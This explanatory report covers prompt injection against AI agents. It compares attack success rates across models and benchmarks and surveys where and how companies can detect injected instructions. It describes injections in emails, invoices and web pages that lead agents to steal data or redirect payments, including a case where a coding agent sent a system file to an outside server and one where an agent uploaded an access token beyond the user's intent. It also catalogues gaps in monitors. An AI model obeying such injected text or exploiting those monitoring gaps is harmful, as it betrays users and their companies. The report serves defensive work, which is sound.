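Most of the coding figures for Fable 5.1 describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters against hacking misuse send suspicious requests to it. In the first coding test, the filters sent it 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks on the requests sent to Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger version of Shade also failed against all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

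These zeros are encouraging, but the filters may have removed the most aggressive attacks before Fable 5.1 could obey them. The combined figure is more useful to a customer anyway, because the customer gets whichever model answers. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

Letting a model reason at length before it acts does not reliably help either. According to Anthropic, in the July tests of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, extended reasoning cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with extended reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

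### What training and safeguards contribute

Tests without safeguards measure the model's own resistance, which depends largely on its training. Guo and colleagues had already shown with GPT-5-Mini that training can strengthen a model's preference for higher-ranking instructions, and recent releases suggest that developers have made large gains. In the July browser test, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. On FrontierBreach, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

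But newer models are not always more resistant. In June, Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, yet browser attacks against it succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 5.9% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. On FrontierBreach, 50.0% of attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 31.4% against the earlier Kimi K3. A company that switches to a newer model for its abilities could make its agent easier to hijack.

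Anthropic's safeguards work separately from the model's own decisions. Its "probes" inspect tool outputs for apparent injections before the model acts on them, and a setting called auto mode adds a second check that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that in the browser tests, the safeguards in use in June cut the rate for Mythos 5 from 29.7% to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero.

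Opus 5 also obeyed no injected instructions across 129 browser scenarios in July, though The Decoder stresses that this result holds only with auto mode on. Anthropic's Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but a company that calls the model from its own software would need to check which of these protections it receives.

In September, all 1,100 browser attempts against Fable 5.1 failed with auto mode on. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. It could be higher, because ten attempts in the same environment are unlikely to be fully independent. In coding, the probes reduced the success rate of the stronger Shade attacker from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

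### FrontierBreach and its higher figures

PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks use simplified tasks and attacks that no longer work on the best models. It built the FrontierBreach benchmark by adding injections to GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks. The injections are modelled on attack methods that its researchers had found in real systems. In one type of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' aims include stealing data and installing ransomware.

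Across the first 21 models tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. The most vulnerable model was xAI's Grok 4.5, where 91.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 33.3% for its successor, Grok 4.7. Small differences in the ranking mean little because of the margins of error, which are 3.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Fable 5.2. The benchmark therefore does not establish which of those two resists better. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 2.4%, with a margin of 2.2 points, and the gap between it and Fable 5.2 is more likely to be real.

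Two models allow a rough comparison with Gray Swan's results. Against Opus 5, 10.0% of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded, as did 4.8% of Gray Swan's attackers within 15 attempts in September. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 33.3% and, in July, 20.0%. PromptArmor's attacks seem considerably more effective against these models, since its success rates are higher with five attempts rather than 15, but the tasks and the models' settings also differ.

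PromptArmor sells AI security, so alarming results help it find customers, and it advertises the benchmark's high success rates against leading models as an advantage over other tests. That is a reason to be careful with the 34.9%, which depends on the attacks PromptArmor chose and on how many weak models it included. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked or that the models are ranked correctly, since the company has no obvious motive to favour Google over Anthropic. FrontierBreach is at least evidence that a model with an attack success rate near zero on one benchmark can still have weaknesses that another group of attackers will find.

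### What a fixed benchmark cannot show

A fixed benchmark tests every model with the same attacks, which makes the results repeatable and easy to compare. But it measures resistance only to attacks that somebody has already collected. Anthropic calls reliance on such tests "a common pitfall", and its results for Mythos 5 show why. On an older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with a hundred. The browser test in the same document gave a much higher figure, 29.7%. Anthropic has since stopped reporting the older benchmark, because its models had scored so well for several releases that the results no longer distinguished them.

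The two versions of Shade show the same problem, even though both attacked coding agents in the same 40 scenarios. The first version's success rate against Opus 5 was 2.68%. The second, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, had a success rate of 90.93%.

Shade's results may in turn exaggerate the danger. It practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that every failed attempt increases the risk that someone notices. This fairly describes an outsider attacking a company's private system, but it fits less well where the company uses a standard product, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise unobserved.

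A company cannot determine its own risk from a benchmark, because its agent has different tools and instructions from those tested. An attack success rate also does not measure how often attackers will try or how much harm a successful attack would do. A 1% rate may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies for an employee to check, but far too high for one that can make payments by itself.

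## Where can a company inspect what its agents send and receive?

A company can inspect an agent's traffic in the agent's own software, on the connection to its tools, at a gateway or proxy between the agent and the model, or at the model provider. The same messages pass through most of these places, but only some inspectors can identify who wrote each part of a message. Authorship matters because the same sentence can be a legitimate rule if the developer wrote it and an attack if a stranger did.

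### What a request and a response contain

A request to a model is usually written in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains tool calls with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and the definition of a weather tool. The model replies with a proposed call that names the tool and gives Paris as the location. The application runs the tool and sends the result in a second request, and the model answers that it is 25°C.

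With a system prompt, the second request has these parts:

| Part of the request | In the example | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's task and rules | The developer |
| Tool definitions | The weather tool's name, description and permitted inputs | Whoever supplies the tool |
| User's message | The question about Paris | The user |
| Earlier model output | The proposed call to the weather tool | The model |
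| Tool output | The temperature, with an identifier that links it to the call | The weather service |

A proposed tool call is only text until the application acts on it, so an inspector that reads the model's reply first can prevent the action. An example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows that one reply can contain both a sentence for the user and a proposed call, so software that checks only the sentence misses the call.

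*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, treats tool outputs as the only part of the context from outside the agent's trust boundary. That assumption holds only if the company also trusts whoever wrote the tool definitions. The paper points out that tool outputs can legitimately contain instructions, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox, so an inspector can't just delete every instruction in them.

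OpenAI's format gives tool outputs their own type of entry, while Anthropic's puts them in marked blocks inside a message with the role "user". A scanner that checks only the role would therefore treat a web page returned by a tool as the user's words. The label also affects the model's behavior. According to Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, Claude treats the content of tool results as untrusted data and may ignore instructions that a developer puts there.

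With Anthropic's interface, the application sends the full history with every request. A payment note that the finance agent reads early in its task therefore crosses the network again at every later step, and an inspector has several chances to catch it. OpenAI lets an application send either the full history or only the new tool output with an identifier for the previous response. In the second case, a network inspector receives the tool output without the user's request, unless it has stored the earlier traffic.

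Models often send a reply in pieces while they are still generating it. OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists the messages that carry these pieces. An inspector can pass the pieces on immediately and risk finding a problem too late, or hold them until the reply is complete and make the user wait. Cloudflare's AI gateway does one or the other, depending on which interface the application uses. One interface checks a streamed reply and logs the result, but the application receives the reply regardless. The other holds the whole reply, checks it and delivers it in one piece.

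### The inspection points compared

| Inspection point | What it can read | Can it tell who wrote each text? | Can it stop an action? | What someone has to change | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The user's request, tool outputs and proposed calls | Yes, if the developers keep track | Yes | Developers add checks to each application or agent platform | The team that builds the agent |
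| Between agent and tools | Tool calls and results, usually without the user's request | It can tell which tool supplied a text, but often not who first wrote it | Yes | Administrators route tool connections through it | The security team |
| AI gateway | Model requests and replies | As far as the application has labelled the parts | Yes, if it checks proposed calls before passing them on | Developers change the address to which each application sends requests | The IT team or a cloud provider |
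| Decrypting proxy | Decrypted traffic in formats it can interpret | Only what it can work out from the traffic | It can block a request, and a proposed call if it can interpret the reply | Administrators route and decrypt traffic, with no change to the applications | The network security team |
| Model provider | Requests, replies and the results of tools the provider runs | As far as the application has labelled the parts | Yes, by withholding the reply | Customers switch on checks, and developers may need to tag outside text | The provider |
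| Browser or device software | Activity on one machine, sometimes including files and commands | Partly | Depends on the product | Administrators install it on each machine | The IT team |

### Inside the agent's software

A company can inspect this traffic in the agent's software, which receives each tool's result before the model does and each proposed call before it runs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends checking tool results before they enter the model's context, using a wrapper that developers can add to existing agents without retraining the model. The paper warns that false alarms are especially harmful here, because they can stop the agent from working properly without anyone noticing.

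Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a ready-made detector that an application can call before or after the model responds, and before or after a tool runs. It returns a score, and the application's code determines what happens next, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. AWS's *Concepts* lists three roles for the submitted text: system, user and assistant. There is no role for a tool, so developers have to give an email or web page one of these three labels. But their own code still has the information about where the text came from, so it can apply a stricter threshold to text from tools.

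Developers can easily leave gaps in inspection. In OpenAI's agent-building kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. In the earlier example of a research agent that passes web summaries to an agent with mailbox access, the second agent's input check wouldn't run. Tool checks run only on the tools developers attach them to. By default, input checks run alongside the model to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool when a check flags a problem. Developers can make the agent wait for the check, or require a person's approval before the agent uses a particular tool.

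Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, does much of this work for the developer. Before an agent uses a tool or looks something up, the service submits the action to the security product Defender for approval, according to Microsoft (2026). Companies can instead connect another detector, which receives the user's message and the planned tool call. It may also receive recent conversation history and tool outputs labeled with the name of the tool that produced them.

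In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks an agent to email a customer. A tool has looked up the customer's address, but the planned email also has a second, hidden recipient. That address appears in neither the user's messages nor the tool output, and the detector blocks the email. A scanner that could read only the outgoing email would have much less evidence that anything was wrong.

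If the detector doesn't answer within one second, the agent uses the tool as though the detector had approved. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead advises refusing the action if a review times out. Microsoft's rule keeps agents working when a detector fails, but an overloaded detector then provides no protection. A company that relies on the detector should track how often it misses the deadline.

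### Between the agent and its tools

Several products sit between agents and MCP servers. One is Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway, which *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes as a proxy that enforces a company's access rules in one place. Such a product can block a call before it reaches the server, or a result before it reaches the agent. It is harder to judge whether a permitted call serves the user's purpose, because the user's request normally goes to the model and not to the tool.

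An "MCP firewall" may control which tools an agent can use without checking for injected instructions. entradiff's *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026) contains the documentation for one that Microsoft had in preview in August 2026. Administrators can allow or block specific servers, tools, methods and protocol versions, which could stop an agent from connecting to an unapproved server or using a tool that deletes files. But none of the documented rules checks the content of tool results, so an injection in an email would still reach the agent through an approved mailbox tool.

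According to its documentation, the firewall also does not cover servers that run on the user's own device or messages sent in batches, although the introduction describes it as inspecting "every MCP interaction". It works only if the company decrypts the traffic.

Google Cloud says its scanning service, Model Armor, examines the content of tool calls, their results and error messages from tools on connections to Google's own MCP servers. It doesn't scan the lists of available tools, which contain the tool descriptions. This gap matters little while Google writes the descriptions, but it would be serious with a stranger's server. Companies can partly fill it with a tool such as MCP-Scan, which checks descriptions before the agent runs. According to *MCP-DPT*, MCP-Scan can also pin trusted tools, which addresses the problem of operators changing a description after approval.

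### AI gateways

An AI gateway is a service that receives model requests from applications and forwards them to the provider. Applications address their requests to the gateway, so it can read them without intercepting a connection meant for someone else. To install one, developers change the address in each application's settings. The gateway can also hold the password-like key to the company's account with the provider. If no other software has this key, the company's applications can use the account only through the gateway.

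Agentgateway and Kong can both send text to Model Armor, but their defaults cover different text. Agentgateway sends the system prompt, the messages and the tool results by default, according to its *Google Model Armor*. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends keeping the default of checking only the last user message, which it says gives the highest accuracy. Agentgateway's default scan would include the payment note in the finance agent's context. Kong's would probably skip the note in OpenAI's format, because a tool output is not a user message in that format.

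By default, agentgateway sends Model Armor only the message text of a model's reply, so the scan probably leaves out any proposed tool calls. A company that wants its gateway to stop harmful actions would need to confirm that the scan includes those tool calls.

Google Cloud's Agent Gateway combines a model gateway with a checkpoint for tools. It screens traffic in both directions between users and the agent, and between the agent and outside models, MCP servers or other agents. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, though, on the user's side it scans only agents built with Google's development kit. On the outgoing side it supports MCP, services that follow OpenAI's format, and a protocol for communication between agents. It doesn't scan PDFs or other uploaded documents in either direction, so a company would need a separate check to catch an injection in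 a supplier's uploaded contract.

### Decrypting proxies

A decrypting proxy is a network device or service that ends an encrypted connection, reads the content and opens a second connection to the real destination. It requires no changes to the applications, so it can cover software the company bought and AI websites that employees use without permission. This is Microsoft's main argument for scanning on the network, and it is a good one for a company with hundreds of applications, especially if the security team doesn't know about all of them.

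But the proxy needs a description of each application's message format. Microsoft's proxy service, Prompt Shield, uses "conversation schemes", which specify where prompts and responses begin and end, according to the company's guide *Configure Prompt Shield for AI Traffic Inspection*. Prompt Shield comes with schemes for nine AI services, including ChatGPT and Claude. For any other application, an administrator enters the web address that receives the prompts and the path to the right field in the JSON.

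In the weather example, the administrator might enter the path to the question about Paris, but the scanner would then miss the tool output, which is in another field. A path to the entire conversation would include both, but the scanner would need another way to separate the user's words from the tool's. Microsoft's setup instructions explain how to find the prompt but do not mention labelling who wrote each part. A change to the application's format could also make the path wrong, and the people who run the proxy may not hear about the change.

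Microsoft's documentation limits Prompt Shield to text prompts of up to 10,000 characters in JSON-based applications, although its announcement says that every application "is protected as-is". Most questions an employee types into a chatbot fit within that limit, but an agent's request can easily exceed it because it may repeat the whole history of the task. Cloudflare likewise lets companies review prompts and responses only for the AI applications it supports, according to its *Monitor prompts and responses*.

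### At the model provider

The provider is in the best position to check the tools it runs itself. When Claude uses a tool that Anthropic runs, such as web search, Anthropic passes the results directly to Claude while it works on the reply. The company's software and network don't handle the web text before the model reads it, so they can't remove an injection in time.

Providers can also use scanners made for their own products, like the probes that Anthropic uses to check tool outputs. When Claude operates a computer, Anthropic runs additional detectors on the screenshots. If the detectors find a possible injection, Anthropic steers Claude to ask the user for confirmation. A gateway or proxy that handles only text could not inspect the screenshots.

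A provider that hosts a model for another company's application may not know where a text came from. In Microsoft's classic Foundry service, for example, the filter normally examines the latest user message. Microsoft says that developers must put special markers around an email or web page to have the filter check it for indirect injection. AWS similarly asks developers to tag the user's input. It explains that a developer's system prompt and a user's attempt to override it can look alike, so the filter needs the tag to tell them apart.

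Foundry can also check proposed tool calls and tool results, but Microsoft currently offers this only for agents built in Foundry's agent service. An agent's settings entirely replace those of its model, so if an administrator gives an agent custom settings and leaves out the tool checks, the filter does not examine that agent's tool traffic.

### Browser and device software

Browser software can read what an employee types into an AI website before the browser encrypts it, but it can't monitor an agent that runs on a server. Software on the device that runs the agent can monitor the agent's actions as well as its messages. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads model traffic on a Linux machine at the point where the encryption library handles it unencrypted. It also records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes, all without changing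 the agent.

In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent followed an injected instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight linked the page to the theft, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. This was a single case, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Monitoring slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. The second model's analysis runs separately from the agent's work, which keeps the delay small but means it may detect an attack only after the data has gone.

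AgentSight connects a model's reply to an action partly by looking for actions within half a second of it, so later actions are harder to trace. *AgentLoupe* (2026) tries to solve this by labeling the files and programs an agent touches, so that investigators can trace a delayed action back to the original prompt.

### Knowing the source or covering every application

An inspector farther from the agent's software has less information about where data came from. In the finance agent's case, the developer can find out that payers write the payment notes and the bank's software writes the amounts, and can have the agent treat the two differently. A gateway can identify the payments tool as the source of both, but usually can't detect that a stranger wrote one of the fields. A proxy may have only a long piece of text to search for suspicious wording.

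If an application pastes an email into the user's message without marking it, no later inspector, including the provider, can tell for certain which text came from the email. Even a better network scanner can only guess from the text, and an attacker can write text that looks as though it came from the user.

To put checks inside the software, someone has to add them to every application. A company with fifty agents may need fifty changes, and it often can't make them in software it bought. Agent platforms reduce the work. In Copilot Studio, for example, one connection to a detector can cover many agents. But each platform covers only its own agents, so a company that uses several platforms has to set up and maintain checks on each one.

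Network inspection works well for catching employees who paste confidential data into unapproved chatbots. Broad coverage matters more in that case than tracing the text's source, because the text obviously comes from the employee and the security team may not know which websites are in use. Network inspection works less well against indirect prompt injection, where the source matters. "Send the report to this address" is an ordinary request from an employee but a warning sign in a supplier's invoice.

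For agents that a company builds itself, the best place to check tool outputs and proposed calls is therefore the agent's own software, with a gateway as a backup in case developers leave out a check. A small change to the software can also improve the later checks by marking outside text in a format that the gateway or provider supports, so that their detectors don't have to infer which parts came from outside.

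## How do detectors decide that a text contains an injected instruction?

Most detectors turn a text into a score between 0 and 1 and flag the text if the score is above a threshold. Some compute the score from the wording alone, some compare the text with what the user asked for, and others measure the text's effect on a model. Companies can also check what the agent is about to do or send, regardless of what it has read.

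### Why the wording may not be enough

Suppose an email from a supplier ends with "please forward this to finance". If an employee has asked the agent to pass incoming invoices to the right department, the agent should forward the email. If the employee asked only for a summary, nobody with authority has asked the agent to forward it. If the invoice is forged, the request is part of a fraud. A detector that receives only the email gets the same input in all three cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

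*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misaligned from aligned instructions by comparing a text with the higher-ranking instruction that sets the task, which for a tool output is the user's request. An instruction is misaligned if it tries to override the task and aligned if it is consistent with the task. Many texts contain neither kind. In the paper's example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns advice to simplify complex sentences. The advice is phrased as an order, but following it is what the user wanted. According to the paper, existing detectors typically treat any instruction as malicious and so raise false alarms on advice like this.

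The definition works best when the request is specific. "Deal with this morning's email" arguably authorises the agent to do some of what the emails ask, without saying which parts. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its detector written rules for such cases. One rule is that an instruction in outside text is harmless if the task requires it. The detector should also treat any instructions in an email from Alice as harmless if the user asks the agent to read that email.

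The rule about Alice would prevent many false alarms, but it is lenient, because someone who asks an agent to read an email has not agreed to everything in it, and the email may not be from Alice. OpenAI compares recognising a well-developed injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Lists of known phrases

The simplest detector compares a text with a list of patterns typical of injections, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. The patterns are usually regular expressions, each of which can cover variations in wording, spacing and capitalization. The result is a match or no match, so there is no score to interpret, and an administrator can look up which pattern caused an alarm.

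These lists are fast and need little computing power, but Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) point out in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that the lists find only patterns somebody has already added. They also match harmless articles about prompt injection, which made up many of the initial matches in Google's search of the web. A phrase list is more useful as a first filter than as the only one. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of defences for agents, combines a phrase list with a trained classifier and a check on the agent's behaviour, according to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*.

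### Small trained classifiers

A small classifier is a language model trained only to label text as harmless or as an attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of them, and all but one had fewer than 600 million parameters. At that size, they are practical to run on every tool output. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Prompt Guard 2 takes about 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre processor, and a smaller version takes about 19.

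To train a classifier, developers collect labelled examples and adjust the model's parameters until attacks get high scores and harmless texts get low ones. Meta used ordinary web text, normal user prompts, known attacks and injections it had generated itself. The finished classifier then processes a new text in four steps:

1. The software splits the text into windows, because the classifier can accept only a limited length. The limits in Liu's comparison ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens.
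2. The classifier gives each window a score.
3. The software keeps the highest score.
4. It flags the text if that score is above the threshold, which was 0.5 by default in Liu's tests.

If *p*(*w*) is the score of window *w*, the score for a text with *n* windows is

$$S = \max\big(p(w_1),\, p(w_2),\, \dots,\, p(w_n)\big)$$

Suppose a contract fills four windows, which score 0.02, 0.01, 0.94 and 0.03. The contract takes the highest score, 0.94, so the software flags it. The average is only 0.25, so a detector that used the average would miss a single suspicious clause in a long document.

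Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely for long documents. If each harmless window has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold and the windows are independent, a harmless document with 20 windows has about an 18% chance of being flagged. A threshold that works for short emails may therefore be too low for contracts.

Some detectors do not split texts. Liu ran each one as its documentation describes, and most cut off any text beyond their input limit, so they never scored the end of a long document. Another classifier, Sheltron, splits text into windows of 1,024 tokens that start every 768 tokens. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a boundary is less likely to cut an instruction in half. A company buying a detector should find out how it handles long texts.

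What a classifier flags also depends on what its developers counted as an attack. Meta's first Prompt Guard had an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. *Prompt Guard 86M* recommended this stricter filter for third-party content, on the assumption that such content would not normally resemble a prompt. Business email often does resemble one, because people use it to ask each other for things. Meta found the label "too broad to be useful" and dropped it in the second version.

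Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. "Please forward this to finance" doesn't override anything, so the classifier isn't meant to flag it, even if an attacker wrote it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that classifiers can give very low scores to injected instructions that sound harmless.

Harmless text can also score high. In one of Liu's tests, the user asked an agent to update a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returned a short message confirming the update. The classifier PIGuard gave this message a score of 1.00. A system that drops flagged text would have stopped the task, although the message contained no instruction. Liu's explanation is that classifiers work best on inputs that look like their training examples. Many classifiers learned from prompts and prose, but tool outputs consist largely of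 field names, records and brief confirmations.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the suspect text and asked whether it contains an injected instruction. The model needs no special training. It can also be given the user's request, which may show whether an action, such as forwarding an invoice, is part of the task.

Liu's judge received the user's request, the name of the tool and up to 6,000 characters of the tool's output. The question was whether the output contained text that tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The judge had to answer with one word, yes or no. Liu did not use the word itself but the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers:

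$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. A company can then set a threshold as it would for a classifier.

The judge's answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Liu told the judge to answer no if the text only contained ordinary requests between people, which suits office email. But the question was about actions, so it did not clearly cover injections that only change how the agent answers the user. One of the two models Liu used as judges missed almost all of these injections. Liu did not test other questions, and a broader one might have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

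The judge in *AgentWatcher* quotes the injected passage, or gives its reasons if it finds none, rather than only answering yes or no. An employee reviewing an alarm can then find the passage immediately, and the software could delete it and keep the rest of the email.

Judges are slower than small classifiers. They are also language models that follow instructions, like the agent, so an attacker can write text meant to influence both. Yu and colleagues make this objection to detectors that rely on prompting.

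Adding the user's request to the input does not improve every detector. When Liu passed the request to Sheltron, which has an input for trusted text, Sheltron flagged more harmless tool outputs than it did without the request. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, and its training may not have covered it.

### Comparing behaviour with and without the text

A detector can also test what a text makes a model do. Yu and colleagues developed a simple version of this test, called CheckTool, for long texts such as emails. The software gives the tool output to a model and checks whether the model proposes a tool call. If the model proposes none, the software passes the text to the agent. Otherwise, it either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the passages that triggered the call. The test might wrongly flag a customer's polite request for a copy of an invoice, and it might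 miss an injection that only distorts a summary.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Each time a tool returns a result, the software saves the agent's state before the next action. It then reruns that step with a cleaned version of the tool output, keeping the user's request and everything else the same. If the model no longer proposes the action, the removed text probably caused it. The reruns have no outside effects because the software doesn't execute the proposed tool calls.

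In the invoice example, suppose the employee asked only for a summary but the agent proposes to forward the email. Without the supplier's sentence, the model would probably propose only the summary, which suggests that the email caused the forwarding. If the employee had asked the agent to pass on invoices, the model would probably propose forwarding with or without the sentence. The comparison can therefore distinguish two cases in which the email's text is identical.

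The cleaned version has to keep the facts that the task needs. For example, removing the amount from an invoice would change the agent's payment even if the invoice were harmless. AgentSentry tries to remove instructions and keep the evidence relevant to the task, so it still has to recognise instructions to some extent. If it removes too little, the two runs may match even though the email caused the action.

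A single comparison may also miss an injection that influences the agent gradually over several steps. AgentSentry uses four kinds of run, varying both the user's input and the tool output, and combines the results across neighbouring steps. When it detects a problem, it cleans the suspect content and lets the agent continue with a revised action. This process requires extra calls to the model.

### Probes that read a model's activations

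As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer of the network. A probe is a small program that estimates from these numbers whether the context contains an injection. The probe can use information that the model has computed but that does not appear in the model's reply.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, built probes for eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They recorded agents working in simulated offices, with and without attacks. At each turn, they took the activations from one layer after the model processed its input and before it produced its first token. They labelled the turn positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

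The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The arithmetic takes very little computation compared with running the model. A few hundred training examples were enough for a fairly good probe. The most informative layer differed between models, from the second of 32 in one to the 38th of 78 in another.

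A probe could learn an accidental feature of its training data instead of recognising injections, so Dong and colleagues tested theirs on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were absent from training. The best probe for each model still ranked a random injected turn above a random clean one at least 93% of the time. The gap between training and test results was larger for probes trained on very few examples, so the risk is real for small training sets.

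Some models obeyed injections even when their activations contained clear evidence of them. To prevent these failures, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injection when the probe's score was high. In difficult tests on Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero.

Jia and colleagues also use a model's internals, but they read its attention values, which measure how strongly the model connects one token with another. A classifier uses the values between each token of the tool output and each token of the user's request to label the output as containing a misaligned instruction, an aligned instruction or no instruction. Misaligned instructions generally had weaker connections to the request. The three-class version was better at finding misaligned instructions than a two-class version, probably because it also learned from examples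 of harmless instructions.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

An input detector can only find problems that are present in the input. An injection worded like ordinary business may pass every scan, and the first clear sign of the attack may be a payment to a stranger. Other harms involve no injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster because it took more initiative than the user intended. A coding agent can also copy insecure code from a popular and well-meant example. LlamaFirewall tries to catch this by analysing the code the agent writes.

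OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a judge that compares each proposed call with the user's goal. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent proposes a weather lookup and a transfer of $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The judge returns a description of the action, the user's goal and its confidence that the two do not match. If that confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.7, the software stops the call.

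The judge can easily catch a transfer unrelated to the user's request. An injection that changes the account number on a genuine invoice is much harder to catch, because the user did ask the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent proposes the right tool and amount. The judge would need the supplier's usual account number to detect the change.

Developers disagree about how much information a judge of actions should receive. Anthropic's auto mode gives the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It omits tool outputs because they may contain injections, and the agent's explanations because they might lead the judge to approve a bad action. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the judge never receives the file, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask to send passwords anywhere.

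This makes the judge harder to manipulate, but it also removes evidence. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge cannot determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search result or invented it. The detector in Microsoft's example of a hidden email recipient relied on this kind of evidence.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, part of LlamaFirewall, differs by checking the agent's reasoning as well as its actions for a change of goal. In Meta's example, a travel-planning agent reads a poisoned review site and starts to summarise the user's chat history instead of planning the trip. AlignmentCheck can stop the agent at that point, before it proposes to send anything. This is an advantage when the reasoning is accurate and complete, but Anthropic's method is safer when the reasoning is misleading.

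To save time, Anthropic doesn't send every action to its judge. Claude Code can read files and edit those within the project without this check. The judge first makes a quick decision on each remaining action and reasons at length only if that decision is to block. OpenAI's judge took a median of about 1.5 seconds with the default model, and the fastest model listed took more than one second. In Copilot Studio, the agent proceeds if a detector doesn't respond within one second, so such a judge would usually be too slow.

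### Secrets, links and destinations

Companies can also scan what an agent sends. Software can find access keys and payment card numbers by their format, or compare outgoing text with a list of the company's own secrets. OpenAI provides a check for personal data such as email addresses. These methods are much less useful for a confidential merger plan, which has no standard format.

The destination of data matters as much as its content. A customer's address belongs in a letter to that customer but not in an email to a stranger. OpenAI gives the example of an agent asked to answer overnight emails that ends up sharing the user's bank statements. A scanner that recognises a bank statement must also check who will receive it, since the user might want to send it to an accountant. Anthropic's auto mode handles this by letting a company list the domains and services it considers its own, so that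 the judge can treat other destinations as external.

Links need a separate check because a web address can contain private data. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a list of trusted sites is not enough because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. Strict lists also cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

OpenAI instead keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled by software that has no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can open it automatically, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's data. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. The check does not show that the page is safe to read. It also would not have prevented the GitHub attacks described earlier, because the credentials could leave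 through GitHub itself.

### After the action

A check can prevent an action only if it finishes before the action runs. OpenAI's judge also examines tool outputs, and in one example it finds the user's bank balance in the answer to a weather query. The software can still stop that data from going further. But if the tool has already sent an email or made a payment, a later check can only report it, and the company has to try to recall the message or recover the money.

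Anthropic's check on subagents, the agents to which another agent delegates work, has a similar limit. A judge reviews a subagent's actions when it returns its results, in case an injection took control of it. If the judge finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results. The warning can protect the main agent, but it cannot restore a file that the subagent has deleted, so the checks on the subagent's individual actions have to prevent the deletion.

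### What each method needs

| Method | What it must have access to | Where a company can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list or small classifier | The unencrypted text | The agent's software, a gateway, a decrypting proxy or the provider |
| Judge of incoming text | The text and the user's request | The agent's software, or any later point that can identify the request |
| Comparison with and without the text | The full context and control over the agent's next step | The agent's software |
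| Activation probe | The numbers computed inside a model | The provider, or a company that runs an open model itself |
| Tool-call check | The user's request and the proposed call, before it runs | The agent's software, or a gateway that can hold the reply |
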